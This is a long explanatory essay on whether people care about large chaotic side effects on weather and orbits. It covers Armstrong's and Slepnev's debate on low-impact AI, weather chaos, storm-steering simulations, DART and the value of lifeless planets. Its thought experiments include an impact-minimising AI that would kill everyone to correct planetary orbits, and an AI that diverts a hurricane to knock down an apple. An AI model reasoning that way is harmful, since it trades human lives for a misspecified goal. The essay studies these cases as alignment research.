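# Large side effects that nobody minds: how to weigh changes to weather and orbits, and whether caring depends on control

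## The question and its terms

Almost every human act changes the later weather. Switching on a fan, for example, moves some air, and such differences grow exponentially in the atmosphere until, after some weeks, different storms form in different places. The weather affects when people travel, meet and go to bed, and therefore which children they conceive. Over very long times, small disturbances may even change the orbits of the planets. Measured by mass moved or lives altered, these are among the largest effects anyone ever has, yet hardly anyone thinks about them. Moral philosophers, and more recently AI researchers, have asked what to make of this neglect. Perhaps people do not mind which storms come or which children are born, or perhaps they would mind but have no way to control such things.

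Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised the question in 2021 with an example about the planets. A powerful AI learns that its work has left the Earth slightly unbalanced in one direction, which will push the planets significantly off their orbits within a billion years, and it can estimate by how much. Suppose its makers told it to keep its impact on the world small, and it measures impact by mass displaced. All living people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, and the Earth weighs about fifteen trillion times as much, so everyone's death would hardly register beside the change in orbits. If killing everyone would help the AI correct the orbits, it would be the better choice by this measure, though nobody would want it.

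Armstrong was arguing against the hope that engineers could first build an AI that is safe in some general sense and add human values afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, supplied the usual test case, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without wrecking anything else. Armstrong objected that no agent can leave the rest of the world alone. It will at least disturb the world through chaotic effects, it may order supplies, and people will react to the mere news that it exists. So the AI has to keep its impact from being large or dangerous, and Armstrong held that human values determine what counts as large or dangerous. How much of those values an AI would have to know is a further dispute.

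Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of proposals for AI that changes little, call this the orbit imbalance problem. They use it to argue against having the AI ignore atoms and track only big, visible things, such as animals, mountains, planets and galaxies. A designer might try this because every act rearranges an enormous number of atoms, but changes to the planets would then far outweigh changes to the animals.

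### Two lists and a reply

Armstrong wrote that people are "completely indifferent" to some very large changes: chaotic changes in the weather, the shifted orbits, and the different people born because different couples across the world meet and date. Armstrong contrasted these with physically smaller changes that people care about intensely, including the survival of humanity, people's personal wealth, whether certain values and ideas last, and whether someone makes or prevents a key invention.

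The lists are less separate than they look, because who is born determines, some decades later, who invents what and which ideas find defenders. A person who cares about key inventions therefore cannot be indifferent to births in every sense, since who is born can determine whether a vaccine exists. That person can still be indifferent in advance, while there is no reason to favour one set of children over another. This distinction is important, and Armstrong did not draw it.

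The orbit example also has a gap, because it shows that people rank lives above orbits but not that they give orbits no weight. Someone who would refuse to kill a stranger to save a cathedral may still love the cathedral. To find out whether people are indifferent, we would have to ask whether they would want the AI to put the planets back if it could do so without anyone having to give anything up. Perhaps they would not, provided the new orbits were as safe as the old ones. But Armstrong called the deviations significant without specifying whether they do any harm. People living on Earth at the time would mind very much if the deviations carried it too close to the Sun for liquid water.

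Vladimir Slepnev, who comments under the name cousin_it, rejected the claim that people are indifferent to these outcomes. Slepnev wrote that people leave them to luck, but that this is "a fact about our limited capabilities, not about our values". If people had enough control over chaotic weather to steer a hurricane away from a coastal city, they would care a great deal where it went.

Slepnev added a case without the usual limits on foresight. A strong AI wants an apple to fall from a table and works out that running a fan for a few minutes will make this happen. The fan disturbs the air, the disturbance grows until it changes a hurricane's track, and that change eventually causes the apple to fall. A person who ran the same fan to cool the kitchen would also alter the path of some future storm, and nobody would complain. But the AI has to reject its plan because it knows about the hurricane.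 Slepnev therefore thinks an AI that can reason through such effects has a harder task than a human, who cannot see them and need not try.

The idea of steering hurricanes predates this exchange. Scientific American's *Can Hurricanes Be Controlled?* recounts that in 2004 Ross Hoffman, a scientist at the firm Atmospheric and Environmental Research, described computer models in which small changes to temperature or humidity re-routed a growing storm. In 2026, after Hurricane Lala washed away homes in Hawaii, cut power to more than 125,000 people and killed at least one, The Free Press asked whether somebody could have sent the storm into the empty Pacific instead. The article drew on a peer-reviewed study from that year, "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", about nudging the atmosphere days in advance to make extreme weather less severe.

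One article is weak evidence of what people in general value, but Slepnev's point hardly needs it. The people who lost their homes minded the hurricane whether or not they had heard of steering one, and the prospect of steering gave them something they might do about it. This seems to me beyond dispute for destructive storms. It is less clear for the vast majority of differences that a fan makes to the weather, such as a cloudy Tuesday instead of a cloudy Wednesday.

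Armstrong's answer addressed those differences, first granting the point about the hurricane. Armstrong replied that people would still be mostly indifferent to shifts in the distribution of weather that preserve most of its features, for example if the same weather came six days early or six days late. This is a much smaller claim than Armstrong's original one, which was that people are completely indifferent to chaotic weather. The new claim is only that they are nearly indifferent to what one may call a pattern-preserving change, which alters particular events, such as which days have storms, but leaves their overall frequency and severity the same.

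The six-day delay is also an unusually gentle example of such a change, because it keeps every storm and moves only the dates. A fan's chaotic effect replaces some storms with others, which may strike other towns. Armstrong's reply succeeds only if the indifference remains when people live in those towns.

### Value, deliberation and responsibility

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first, about value, is whether a world in which the hurricane misses the city is better than one in which it hits. That question has an answer even if no agent influenced the hurricane. The second, about deliberation, is whether somebody deciding to run a fan ought to take the hurricane into account. The answer depends on what that person can find out. The third, about responsibility, is whether the people of the city may hold the fan's owner to account if the hurricane hits.

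In ordinary life, a person can contribute to an outcome, take it into account beforehand or be responsible for it without doing all three. A harbour master must take an approaching storm into account, though nobody is responsible for the storm. A factory owner who pours a solvent into a river without reading the label never deliberates about the fish, but is responsible for their deaths because reading the label was easy. The owner of an ordinary fan may have contributed to something terrible, but had nothing to weigh beforehand and deserves no blame.

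Armstrong's phrase "completely indifferent" is a claim about what people value. The most familiar evidence for it is that nobody thinks about hurricanes before lifting a finger, but that only shows what people deliberate about. Slepnev was right that indifference does not follow, since people don't deliberate about many things they care about when deliberating would not help.

But Slepnev's reply does not establish the opposite conclusion either. People's inability to steer the weather explains why they would ignore it even if they cared, but leaves open how much of it they do care about. Someone with full control over next month's clouds may have strong views about hail at harvest and none about the shapes of the clouds. The hurricane is the case that most favours Slepnev's view, as the six-day delay is for Armstrong's.

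### The terms

Several words in this debate have loose everyday meanings, and some of the disputes dissolve once the meanings are fixed.

- A side effect is a result of an act that is no part of the act's aim. A builder who drills into a wall to hang a shelf wakes the neighbour's baby.
- A diffuse effect is one spread over so many things, places or people that no single part of it stands out. A chimney lays a film of soot over a whole city, too thin to notice on any one windowsill.
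- An agent influences an outcome if the outcome would have differed had the agent acted otherwise, whether or not anyone could tell how. A shopper who stops to tie a shoelace holds up the person behind, who misses a bus and meets a future spouse at the stop.
- Control is influence joined with enough foresight and choice of acts to bring about one outcome rather than another. A driver at a junction can turn left or right and knows where each road goes.
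- A foreseeable effect is one whose probability, on the agent's evidence, depends on which act the agent chooses. Driving drunk raises the chance of a crash, even though most such journeys end safely.
- The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5.

A person is indifferent between two outcomes if they have no preference between them. A prisoner who badly wants to leave is not indifferent, even if he never tries the locked door.

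Slepnev's fan example shows why the definition of a side effect mentions the aim. The AI redirects the hurricane to get the apple down, so the hurricane is part of its plan. The side effect is the damage to the houses that the hurricane flattens on its way.

The gap between influence and control is widest in an example from Naiff and Goel. A person lifts a finger, and the disturbance eventually changes the weather. The weather delays a couple's conception of a child by seconds, so a genetically different child is born, whose life changes the later history of the world. The person has influenced all of that history without controlling any of it. They can be nearly certain that lifting the finger will change who is born, but they cannot have any evidence that it makes one particular birth more likely than another, so no particular birth is a foreseeable effect.

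Naiff and Goel observe that when people talk informally about avoiding side effects, they usually mean effects that someone could to some extent predict. This describes ordinary speech fairly, but it would be an unhelpful definition. It would exclude unpredictable effects by definition, and whether those effects should count is a large part of what Armstrong and Slepnev were arguing about.

People can also foresee a pattern without controlling its details. Someone who burns coal cannot choose which heatwave will be hotter as a result, or name anyone who will suffer, but they can know that burning it makes hotter heatwaves more likely. The effect is diffuse but foreseeable, and it changes the pattern, so Armstrong's reply about the six days does not excuse it.

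Expected value makes it possible to state exactly how an outcome can matter enormously and yet drop out of a decision. Write P(o | a) for the probability of outcome o if the agent does act a, and V(o) for the value of that outcome. Then

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. To choose between act a and act b, the agent needs only the difference between their expected values:

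EV(a) − EV(b) = Σ [P(o | a) − P(o | b)] × V(o).

An outcome that is equally probable under both acts contributes nothing to this difference, however good or bad it is. Suppose a hurricane would do $10 billion of damage to a city, and that, given everything the owner of a fan knows, the chance of its striking this season is 3% whether the fan is on or off. The possible hurricane then gives the owner no reason to leave the fan off. But if the owner learned from a forecasting model that running the fan raises the chance to 3.1%, the expected damage from running it would be $10 million higher, far more than it is worth to get an apple onto the floor.

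The owner's values and the $10 billion are the same in both cases, and only the evidence changed. This is the strongest way to put Slepnev's point, but it relies on an assumption that philosophers dispute, that an agent with no idea which way an act will push the weather may reasonably treat the two probabilities as equal. It also assumes that a fan can push the weather that far, which is a question for physics.

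## How far small acts change weather and orbits

A fan can redirect a hurricane only if the atmosphere magnifies the small difference that the fan makes. Imagine two Earths with identical weather, except that on one of them somebody has just switched on a fan. In a chaotic system the gap between two such worlds grows in proportion to its own size, like a debt at compound interest:

d(t) = d0 · e^(λt).

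Here d0 is the gap at the start, t is the time since then, and λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast the gap grows. The gap doubles about every 0.7/λ. If it doubles every five days, it is 64 times its original size after a month and about a billion times after five months. It stops growing when the weather on the two Earths differs as much as it does between any two Januaries, because weather can hardly differ more than that.

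Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered this growth by accident in 1961. To repeat part of a computer weather simulation, he typed in starting numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places where the machine had kept six. The new run followed the old one at first but gradually diverged, and after a couple of simulated months the two no longer resembled each other. In 1963 he published a much simpler model with the same property, made up of three equations for how heat moves through a layer of air.

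### Two kinds of unpredictability

The 1963 model is chaotic, but it puts no final limit on forecasting. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size D. Rearranging the formula gives the time this takes:

T = (1/λ) · ln(D/d0).

If errors double every five days, each tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by about 17 days. A forecaster with good enough instruments could therefore forecast any number of days ahead.

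In 1969 Lorenz proposed something more drastic, which Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains with a simple sum. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. Take a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts seven days ahead. Boxes half as wide let the model follow smaller eddies, but if errors in those eddies double twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds less than two. However small the boxes become, the forecast never reaches beyond

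7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, after a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid flow have this property. The evidence for it comes from turbulence theory and simulations.

For someone running a fan, the two kinds of chaos differ mainly in how soon the draught changes large-scale weather. It takes months if disturbances of all sizes grow at the same rate, but only a few weeks if smaller ones grow faster.

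*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) summarises how simulations produce the faster growth. Tiny differences first grow where there are thunderstorms and heavy rain, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds on the two Earths no longer match. Waves in the air then carry the differences outward, and over the following days they grow to affect whole regions of high and low pressure. After about two weeks, even the largest weather patterns on the two Earths are unrelated.

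*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) shows that estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted have gradually risen. The familiar figure of two weeks dates from 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model. More realistic models have since given about 15 days for the middle latitudes if forecasters cut their initial errors tenfold. With almost perfect starting data, the figures are 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics. Averages over many forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days.

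Vonich and Hakim argue that the limit of weather prediction lies much further out. They took 732 starting times across 2020 and, for each one, repeatedly adjusted the starting weather until the forecast from GraphCast, an AI weather model, came close to what had happened. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than ordinary ones. When they tuned a smaller set over 32 days, the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days. But they needed to know the outcome to make these adjustments. And when they gave the same adjusted weather to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21% at best. If the adjustments had mainly corrected mistakes in the observations, the second model should have improved nearly as much as the first, so much of the improvement probably came from cancelling out GraphCast's own errors.

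### Whether AI models contain the butterfly

AI weather models may also be unsuitable for finding the limit. Selz and Craig ran six of them, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty. They compared the results with a physics-based model fine enough to form individual storm clouds. None of the AI models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, the differences between runs showed no rapid early growth, and in others that growth came from numerical noise. Some also gave different results on a different type of processor.

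In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) studied four models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors in these models spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the fast initial growth of the smallest errors.

The cause seems to be the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, using a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of identical design on data that varied in completeness. A network trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. One trained on all the variables at the shortest interval showed rapid error growth much like the toy atmosphere's, but its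 forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. Its forecasts remained useful for 9.3 days when run in 24-hour steps, but for only 2 days in one-hour steps, where small errors grew much faster.

Small errors grow exponentially in models like GraphCast, as in the chaotic system Lorenz described in 1963. But these models lack the even faster growth of the smallest errors, which would set a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. A 33-day forecast in GraphCast is therefore weak evidence about the real atmosphere, and the best estimate of the limit is still between two and three weeks.

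None of the simulations here tested anything as slight as a fan. The differences between Selz and Craig's runs were tiny, but they covered the whole globe. Friction stops a fan's draught within minutes, but a small difference remains because the air is left very slightly warmer. Nobody can test the effect outdoors, because there is no second atmosphere without the fan for comparison. The claim that a fan changes next month's storms is therefore an inference from models. It is a strong inference, because for it to be wrong the atmosphere would have to wipe out small differences completely, and nobody has found a process that would do so.

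### Steering storms in simulations

If small disturbances can change a storm, well-chosen ones might steer it. The simplest test uses Lorenz's 1963 model, whose state traces a path shaped like a butterfly's two wings and flips between them at irregular times. Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* describes how Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun, of Japan's RIKEN research institute, tried to keep it on one wing. They ran two copies from the same starting point and left one alone. Every eight steps, they took a slightly inaccurate reading of the untouched copy and made three forecasts from it. If any forecast showed a flip, they gave the other copy the same tiny push at each step until the next reading. They made 40 runs of 1,000 cycles each for every combination of push size and forecast length. When the forecasts extended far enough ahead, the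 system stayed on the chosen wing at least 80% of the time.

Miyoshi and Sun needed only short-range forecasts. They looked a short way ahead, pushed the system, then looked again and corrected. An agent could therefore keep a chaotic system within bounds for years without being able to predict its state a month ahead, which matters for the dispute about control. The pushes can also be very weak. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026), the study behind the Free Press article, reports controlling the 1963 model with less than 0.03% of the system's energy. A somewhat richer model of the jet stream took less than 2% for most of the run.

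In *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, Huang (2026) tried to steer a simulated Hurricane Sandy in Aurora, one of the six models that Selz and Craig tested. The real Sandy turned west into New Jersey in 2012, killed 233 people and did $65 billion of damage. Huang changed the simulated air once, seven days before the end of the forecast, at three places in the Caribbean where neighbouring parcels of air were about to separate unusually fast. The change imitated cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles that make water in clouds freeze and give off heat.

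| Change to the air | Shift of Sandy's track after seven days |
|---|---|
| Three chosen Caribbean sites, each 300 km in radius | 361 km |
| Same treatment at random Caribbean sites, mean of five trials | 98 km |
| Chosen sites, 100 km in radius | 18 km |
| Chosen sites, 10 km in radius | 0 km |
| Chosen sites, 300 km in radius, near-realistic seeding strength | 9 km |
| Three Pacific sites, milder warming over much wider areas | 508 km |

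In the most successful Caribbean run, the nudge displaced Sandy by only a few dozen kilometres over five days. The storm then reached the region where winds from the continent determined which way it would turn, and a displacement of 36 km was enough to send it towards the open Atlantic instead.

The chosen sites moved the storm 3.7 times as far as random ones did on average. But the title's "small perturbations" are small only compared with the atmosphere. They warmed the air by 13 to 21°C, depending on height, within three circles each nearly as large as Italy. The effect almost vanished at a strength close to what cloud seeding can do today. Huang presents the work as a study of sensitivity and says nobody could carry out such an intervention at present.

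Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, looked instead for small changes that would make storms worse. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. Using NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with machine learning, they searched for changes to the starting weather that would produce a deep storm off the American east coast 48 hours later. The search ran for 1,000 rounds and penalized large changes. The unaltered forecast gave a central pressure of 976 hectopascals near Nova Scotia (lower pressure means a more violent storm). In the altered forecast, the storm turned west, as Sandy had, and its pressure fell to 919, well below Sandy's minimum of 940. The same procedure turned four other hurricanes into storms deeper than Sandy.

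Hakim and Agrawal then tried 1,000 random changes to the starting temperatures, with about the same average size as the changes the search had found. None produced a storm close to the altered one in strength or position. This suggests that random disturbances rarely combine in the way needed to create a disaster. It also shows how much more influence an agent would have if it knew which changes to make.

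Neither study shows how a real hurricane would respond. Hakim and Agrawal used a model too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, so even their unaltered Fiona was far weaker than the real one, and they do not know how probable their altered storms are. Aurora was trained on weather records that include Sandy, does not enforce the conservation of energy, and does not reproduce the fast growth of small errors. In the real atmosphere, countless other disturbances would be growing over the same seven days and might push the storm back or somewhere else. If someone nudged a real storm and it missed a city, that single case could not establish that the storm would otherwise have hit. Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control*, damped extremes in two simplified models with small, localised pushes, but they say practical weather control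 is still far off.

### Chaos among the planets

The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, though far more slowly. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated their motion over 200 million years and found that small errors grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every five million years. Laskar's rule of thumb rounds this to a factor of ten every ten million years:

d(T) ≈ d0 · 10^(T/10), with T in millions of years.

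An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to 150 metres after ten million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. These figures round the growth up slightly, to a factor of ten every ten million years. If the error grew by exactly a factor of e every five million years, it would take 115 million years to get that large. By then nobody can predict which side of the Sun the Earth will be on at a given date.

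The size and shape of the Earth's orbit are much steadier than the Earth's position along it, so uncertainty about that position need not harm anyone. However, in 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the planets for the next five billion years 2,501 times, varying the size of Mercury's orbit by less than a metre. In about 1% of the runs Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated, and in one of them the disturbance spread until a planet could collide with the Earth, more than three billion years from now. A difference of less than a metre today may therefore determine whether the Earth survives, but no one can tell which differences are dangerous.

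One detail of Armstrong's orbit example is impossible under Laskar's rule. The AI could not estimate how far the planets will have moved in a billion years, because an error would grow by a factor of 10^100 over that time. To predict the Earth's position even to within its distance from the Sun, the AI would have to know the Earth's present position to about 10^-89 metres, and an atomic nucleus is about 10^-15 metres across. The AI could predict only that the Earth would be somewhere else on its orbit than it would otherwise have been. Almost anything the AI did would have that effect, so it gives no reason to prefer one act to another.

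Because momentum is conserved, forces between the parts of a body cannot change the course of its centre of mass. If the AI piled all its factories on one side of the planet, the rest of the Earth would shift very slightly the other way and the centre of mass would stay on course. The new arrangement of mass would change the pull between the Earth and the Moon by a minute amount, and chaos could then magnify that change. But the AI could push the planet directly only if something carried momentum away from it.

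Every space probe that leaves the Earth for good slightly changes the Earth's orbit. A one-tonne probe that departs at 3 km per second changes the Earth's speed by about 5 × 10^-19 metres per second, which moves the Earth by less than the width of an atom after a year. If Laskar's rule holds for differences that small, in a little over 200 million years that one launch will have put the Earth on a different part of its orbit from where it would otherwise have been. Space agencies have launched many such probes, and nobody has objected on these grounds.

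The AI could estimate the deviation if the push were strong and steady enough to outweigh the chaos. But widening the Earth's orbit by 1% means changing its speed by about 150 metres per second. The AI would have to throw roughly 9 × 10^22 kg of material, more than the mass of the Moon, into space at 10 km per second, so the imbalance would not be slight. A thought experiment may grant the AI impossible knowledge, so the example can still test what people value, but no real designer will face the choice in that form.

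### The asteroid that NASA moved

People can deliberately change the orbit of an object much smaller than a planet and predict the result over years rather than aeons. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid, to change its orbit around a larger one, Didymos. According to NASA, the impact shortened the 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes.

The crash also changed the path of both asteroids around the Sun. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) reports the first measurement of such a change caused by humans. A team led by Rahil Makadia, of the University of Illinois, tracked the pair by radar and by timing when it passed in front of stars. The pair's speed along its orbit had fallen by 11.7 ± 1.3 micrometres per second, or about 4 centimetres an hour. Slowing down let the pair drop slightly closer to the Sun, which shortened each orbit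 by 0.15 seconds. With each orbit, which takes about two years, the pair gets about 3 km further ahead of where it would have been.

Momentum explains the size of the change. The spacecraft brought some, and the debris from the crash carried more away. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) points out that some of the debris may stay in orbit around the two asteroids, in which case its momentum stays with them. Only debris that escapes can add to the push on their path around the Sun. Makadia's team found that the escaping debris roughly doubled the effect of the spacecraft alone.

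By the definitions used here, the change to the solar orbit was a side effect, because NASA was aiming to change the smaller orbit. It was foreseeable, and nobody minded it because the pair does not threaten the Earth. For another asteroid, the same change in speed, a few centimetres an hour, could over enough years determine whether it hit the Earth. The astronomers could measure the change because they could calculate where the pair would have been without the crash, but nobody can make that calculation for a particular fan's effect on next month's hurricanes.

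### Influence, foresight and control

The owner of the fan changes the weather and the agency that launches a probe changes the Earth's position, but neither can know in which direction the change will go.

People just as often foresee events they cannot influence. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot prevent them. Three days before a hurricane makes landfall, people in its path know roughly where it will strike, but they can only prepare for it. Huang's map of sensitive places would do little to help a forecaster move the storm, because even in simulation a nudge of near-realistic strength moved it only 9 km.

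NASA controlled the orbit of Dimorphos, and Miyoshi and Sun controlled the Lorenz model. No one can yet control a hurricane. But in the simulations of Fiona, a person who made one of the thousand random changes would have influenced the storm without knowing what the effect would be. With the results of the search, that person could have controlled it, bringing it to the coast with a change of about the same size.

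## Whether a large change matters if nobody minds it

Since NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, Dimorphos and its larger companion Didymos have moved several kilometres ahead of where they would otherwise have been, and no creature is better or worse off for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a change like that could matter, because they disagree about what makes anything matter. Astronomers take an interest in the asteroids, so a cleaner example is an imaginary lifeless planet around a star so distant that nobody will ever see it. A runaway machine pushes the planet a million kilometres further along its orbit and then grinds its mountains flat, and no person or animal ever feels any effect.

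### What the main theories imply

Hedonists believe that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. The machine causes neither, so to a hedonist nothing important has happened, and this would be true even if the planet were a thousand times heavier.

Desire theorists think that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not they feel satisfied. If a man wants his letters burned after his death and his brother publishes them, the brother thwarts the man's desire even though the man never finds out. Similarly, an astronomer might want every planet to stay as it formed, and the machine would thwart that desire without anybody knowing. Many desire theorists would ignore this desire, because it is hard to see how the state of an unseen planet could make the astronomer's own life go better. If they count it, the flattened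 mountains matter, but only because somebody happens to want the planet left as it formed.

According to objective-list theorists, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Somebody has to have the knowledge or the friends, so changes to an uninhabited planet still do not matter. They would matter only if the list also included something that can exist without anyone, such as beauty. Flattening the planet's mountains might then be a loss, but pushing it along its orbit would not be, because it would look the same.

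Other philosophers think that nature has value in itself. Most of them have living nature in mind, and only a few include bare rock.

### Moore's two worlds

Henry Sidgwick, a leading nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought it obvious that beauty in nature is worth producing only if somebody might see it. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore answered with a thought experiment in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagined one world containing whatever the reader most admires on Earth, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, in perfect proportion, and another that is simply one heap of filth. Nobody could ever live in either world or see it. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist than the filthy one.

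He gave unseen beauty little weight, admitting that any real choice would affect conscious beings and that some of those effects would always come first. But if beauty makes one option better in even a single case where nothing else is at stake, then something can be good without being good for anyone.

Moore later gave this view up, as Lamb (2018) recounts in *The Last Man*. Even in *Principia Ethica*, he called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of somebody appreciating it. By 1912 he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience. The argument depends on the reader sharing Moore's reaction to the two worlds, so his later distrust of that reaction weakens the argument, though it does not refute it.

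But Moore's comparison may be unreliable, because the reader has to picture both worlds even though nobody in them observes them. He describes the ugly world as a heap containing everything "most disgusting to us", so a reader who recoils from it may only be reacting to an imagined smell. Suppose instead that each world were described by a long table giving the position of every atom. Few people would prefer one table to the other until they learned which was the beautiful world. If they then preferred it, it would be hard to tell whether they cared about the world itself or about the picture that the word "beautiful" brings to mind.

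Even if Moore was right in 1903, little follows about the weather. He made his two worlds differ in beauty as much as he could, whereas a pattern-preserving change replaces one set of clouds with another about as beautiful. Someone who would choose the mountains over the filth can still be indifferent to whether it is cloudy on Tuesday or Wednesday.

### The last man

In 1973 Richard Routley, a philosopher at the Australian National University, devised a similar example about destruction. The last person alive after a worldwide collapse sets about killing every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly if need be. Routley was attacking a principle he considered basic to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man obeys this principle because there is nobody else to harm, so if he still acts wrongly, the principle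 is false.

Routley added a second version of the example to meet the possible objection that the last man only shows a vicious character, since he seems to kill for fun. In this version there is a large last generation, whom radiation has made sterile. They humanely kill all the wild animals and turn the forests into quarries and plantations, perhaps to meet reasonable needs or just to keep themselves busy. When the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott retold the example in 1979, he made these people bitter. Lamb points out that this spoils the example, because it restores the bad motive Routley had removed.

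A more serious objection, from Don Mannison of the University of Queensland, is that the example works only on people who already feel that the last man acts wrongly, and it is unclear what Routley could say to anyone else. Mannison argued that a survey would not help, because it could show only that this response is common, and Routley had to show that it is correct. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, tried the same idea on works of art. He suggested that if everyone were certain to die next Christmas Day, people who cared about art would also regret the loss of great works on the same day. Lamb doubts that many people feel this way.

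The last man also kills animals, so a hedonist who counts animals can condemn him for cutting short lives that would have contained pleasure, even if he kills without causing pain. For the example to test whether anything matters apart from feeling, he would have to destroy only things that feel nothing, such as ferns. But even a fern is alive, unlike the planet that the machine flattened. Suppose the last man spares every living thing on Earth and, just before he dies, presses a button that grinds down the mountains of Mars. Someone may object to this too, but they would need a different reason, because mountains are not alive.

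Routley considered repairing the principle by forbidding acts that would harm people if they were there, but found this inadequate. It would do little to protect Mars, because anyone there without a spacesuit would die before the act could harm them.

### Whether lifeless planets have value in themselves

The American environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III argued in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System* (1986) that lifeless nature also produces things with a form and history of their own, and that people ought to respect the most distinctive ones. One of his six rules is to protect any place that deserves a proper name for what it is. In Rolston's view, military commanders should not blow up Phobos, a moon of Mars, just to test weapons. Engineers might simulate a nuclear meltdown on Mare Imbrium, one of the Moon's lava plains, but not in the crater Tycho, which is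 of greater historical interest.

Rolston considered the objection that asking what Pluto is worth makes no more sense than asking whether it is 9 p.m. Eastern Standard Time there. He replied that people might learn to see value in how planets form. Craters look meaningless, but they come from the same kind of collisions that gathered rock into planets, without which there would be no Earth and no life. The collisions led to something valuable, but that does not show that the craters are valuable now, any more than a bus stop becomes valuable because two people met there and had a child.

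In *On the Moral Permissibility of Terraforming*, Schwartz (2012) found no good reason in Rolston's rules against terraforming a lifeless planet, or giving it an Earth-like environment. Schwartz argued that having a name doesn't show that a place deserves protection, since even the student seats in a Michigan sports arena have one. Schwartz also argued that Mars would become more historically interesting if explorers discovered that extinct aliens had once terraformed it, so it is unclear why human terraforming should make it less so.

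Schwartz also found that people who care only about human interests have more reason to protect a sterile planet than people who value all living things do. Scientists may want to study the planet untouched, and others may find it beautiful. Someone who values living things for their own sake has none to protect there, and might welcome terraforming because it would let life spread.

Several other philosophers have tried to say what would give a lifeless place value. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) discusses the view of Woodruff Sullivan, who compared planets to species, each valuable as a unique part of the whole. But every boulder is unique in some respect, so people cannot decide what to protect by uniqueness alone. According to an article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, Ronald Sandler sets a stricter condition, that an environmental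 collective must be goal-directed to have inherent worth, which a lifeless planet is not.

Robert Sparrow's objection to terraforming is more about the people who would do it than about the planet. Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?* quotes him describing it as "arrogant vandalism" that shows hubris and insensitivity to beauty. Those faults might make deliberate terraforming wrong even if Mars has no value in itself. But this is no reason to worry about side effects that people neither intend nor notice, because an ordinary act like running a fan isn't arrogant.

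Some people mind what happens to lifeless places. Eos reported that a group of mainly Australian academics had drafted a Declaration of the Rights of the Moon, including a right to continue its "vital cycles" unaltered by humans. Even *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (2026) lists the objection that Mars has intrinsic value as a desert world shaped by four billion years of geology.

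These arguments are for protecting the form and history of a place. They give no reason to care where a planet is in its orbit on a given date, with the possible exception of the appeal to the Moon's "vital cycles", which might include its orbit. Most people who think Mars has value in itself could therefore accept the shifted orbits in Armstrong's example, as long as the planets stayed intact.

### Why size is a poor guide but a useful sign

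The AI in that example went wrong because it measured importance by mass. What people value usually depends on how something is arranged or on what somebody experiences, and neither has much to do with weight. Rolston suggests that a single human brain, at about a kilogram, may contain more organisation than the Andromeda galaxy. Erasing the only copy of a novel from a computer moves almost no matter. But the Earth travels about 2.6 million km around the Sun every day, and that is no cause for concern.

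A large physical change can be a warning even if nobody minds the change itself. Naiff and Goel give the example of the Moon, whose disappearance would matter even to people who care nothing for it, because it would affect things they do care about. The tides would shrink, for example, and animals that time their breeding by moonlight would lose their cue. More generally, it makes sense to watch something nobody values if any large change in it would bring a large change in something people do value.

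But this works in only one direction. If the Moon vanished, a great deal would have gone wrong on Earth, but the Moon staying in place wouldn't show that people were safe, since a plague could kill everyone without moving it.

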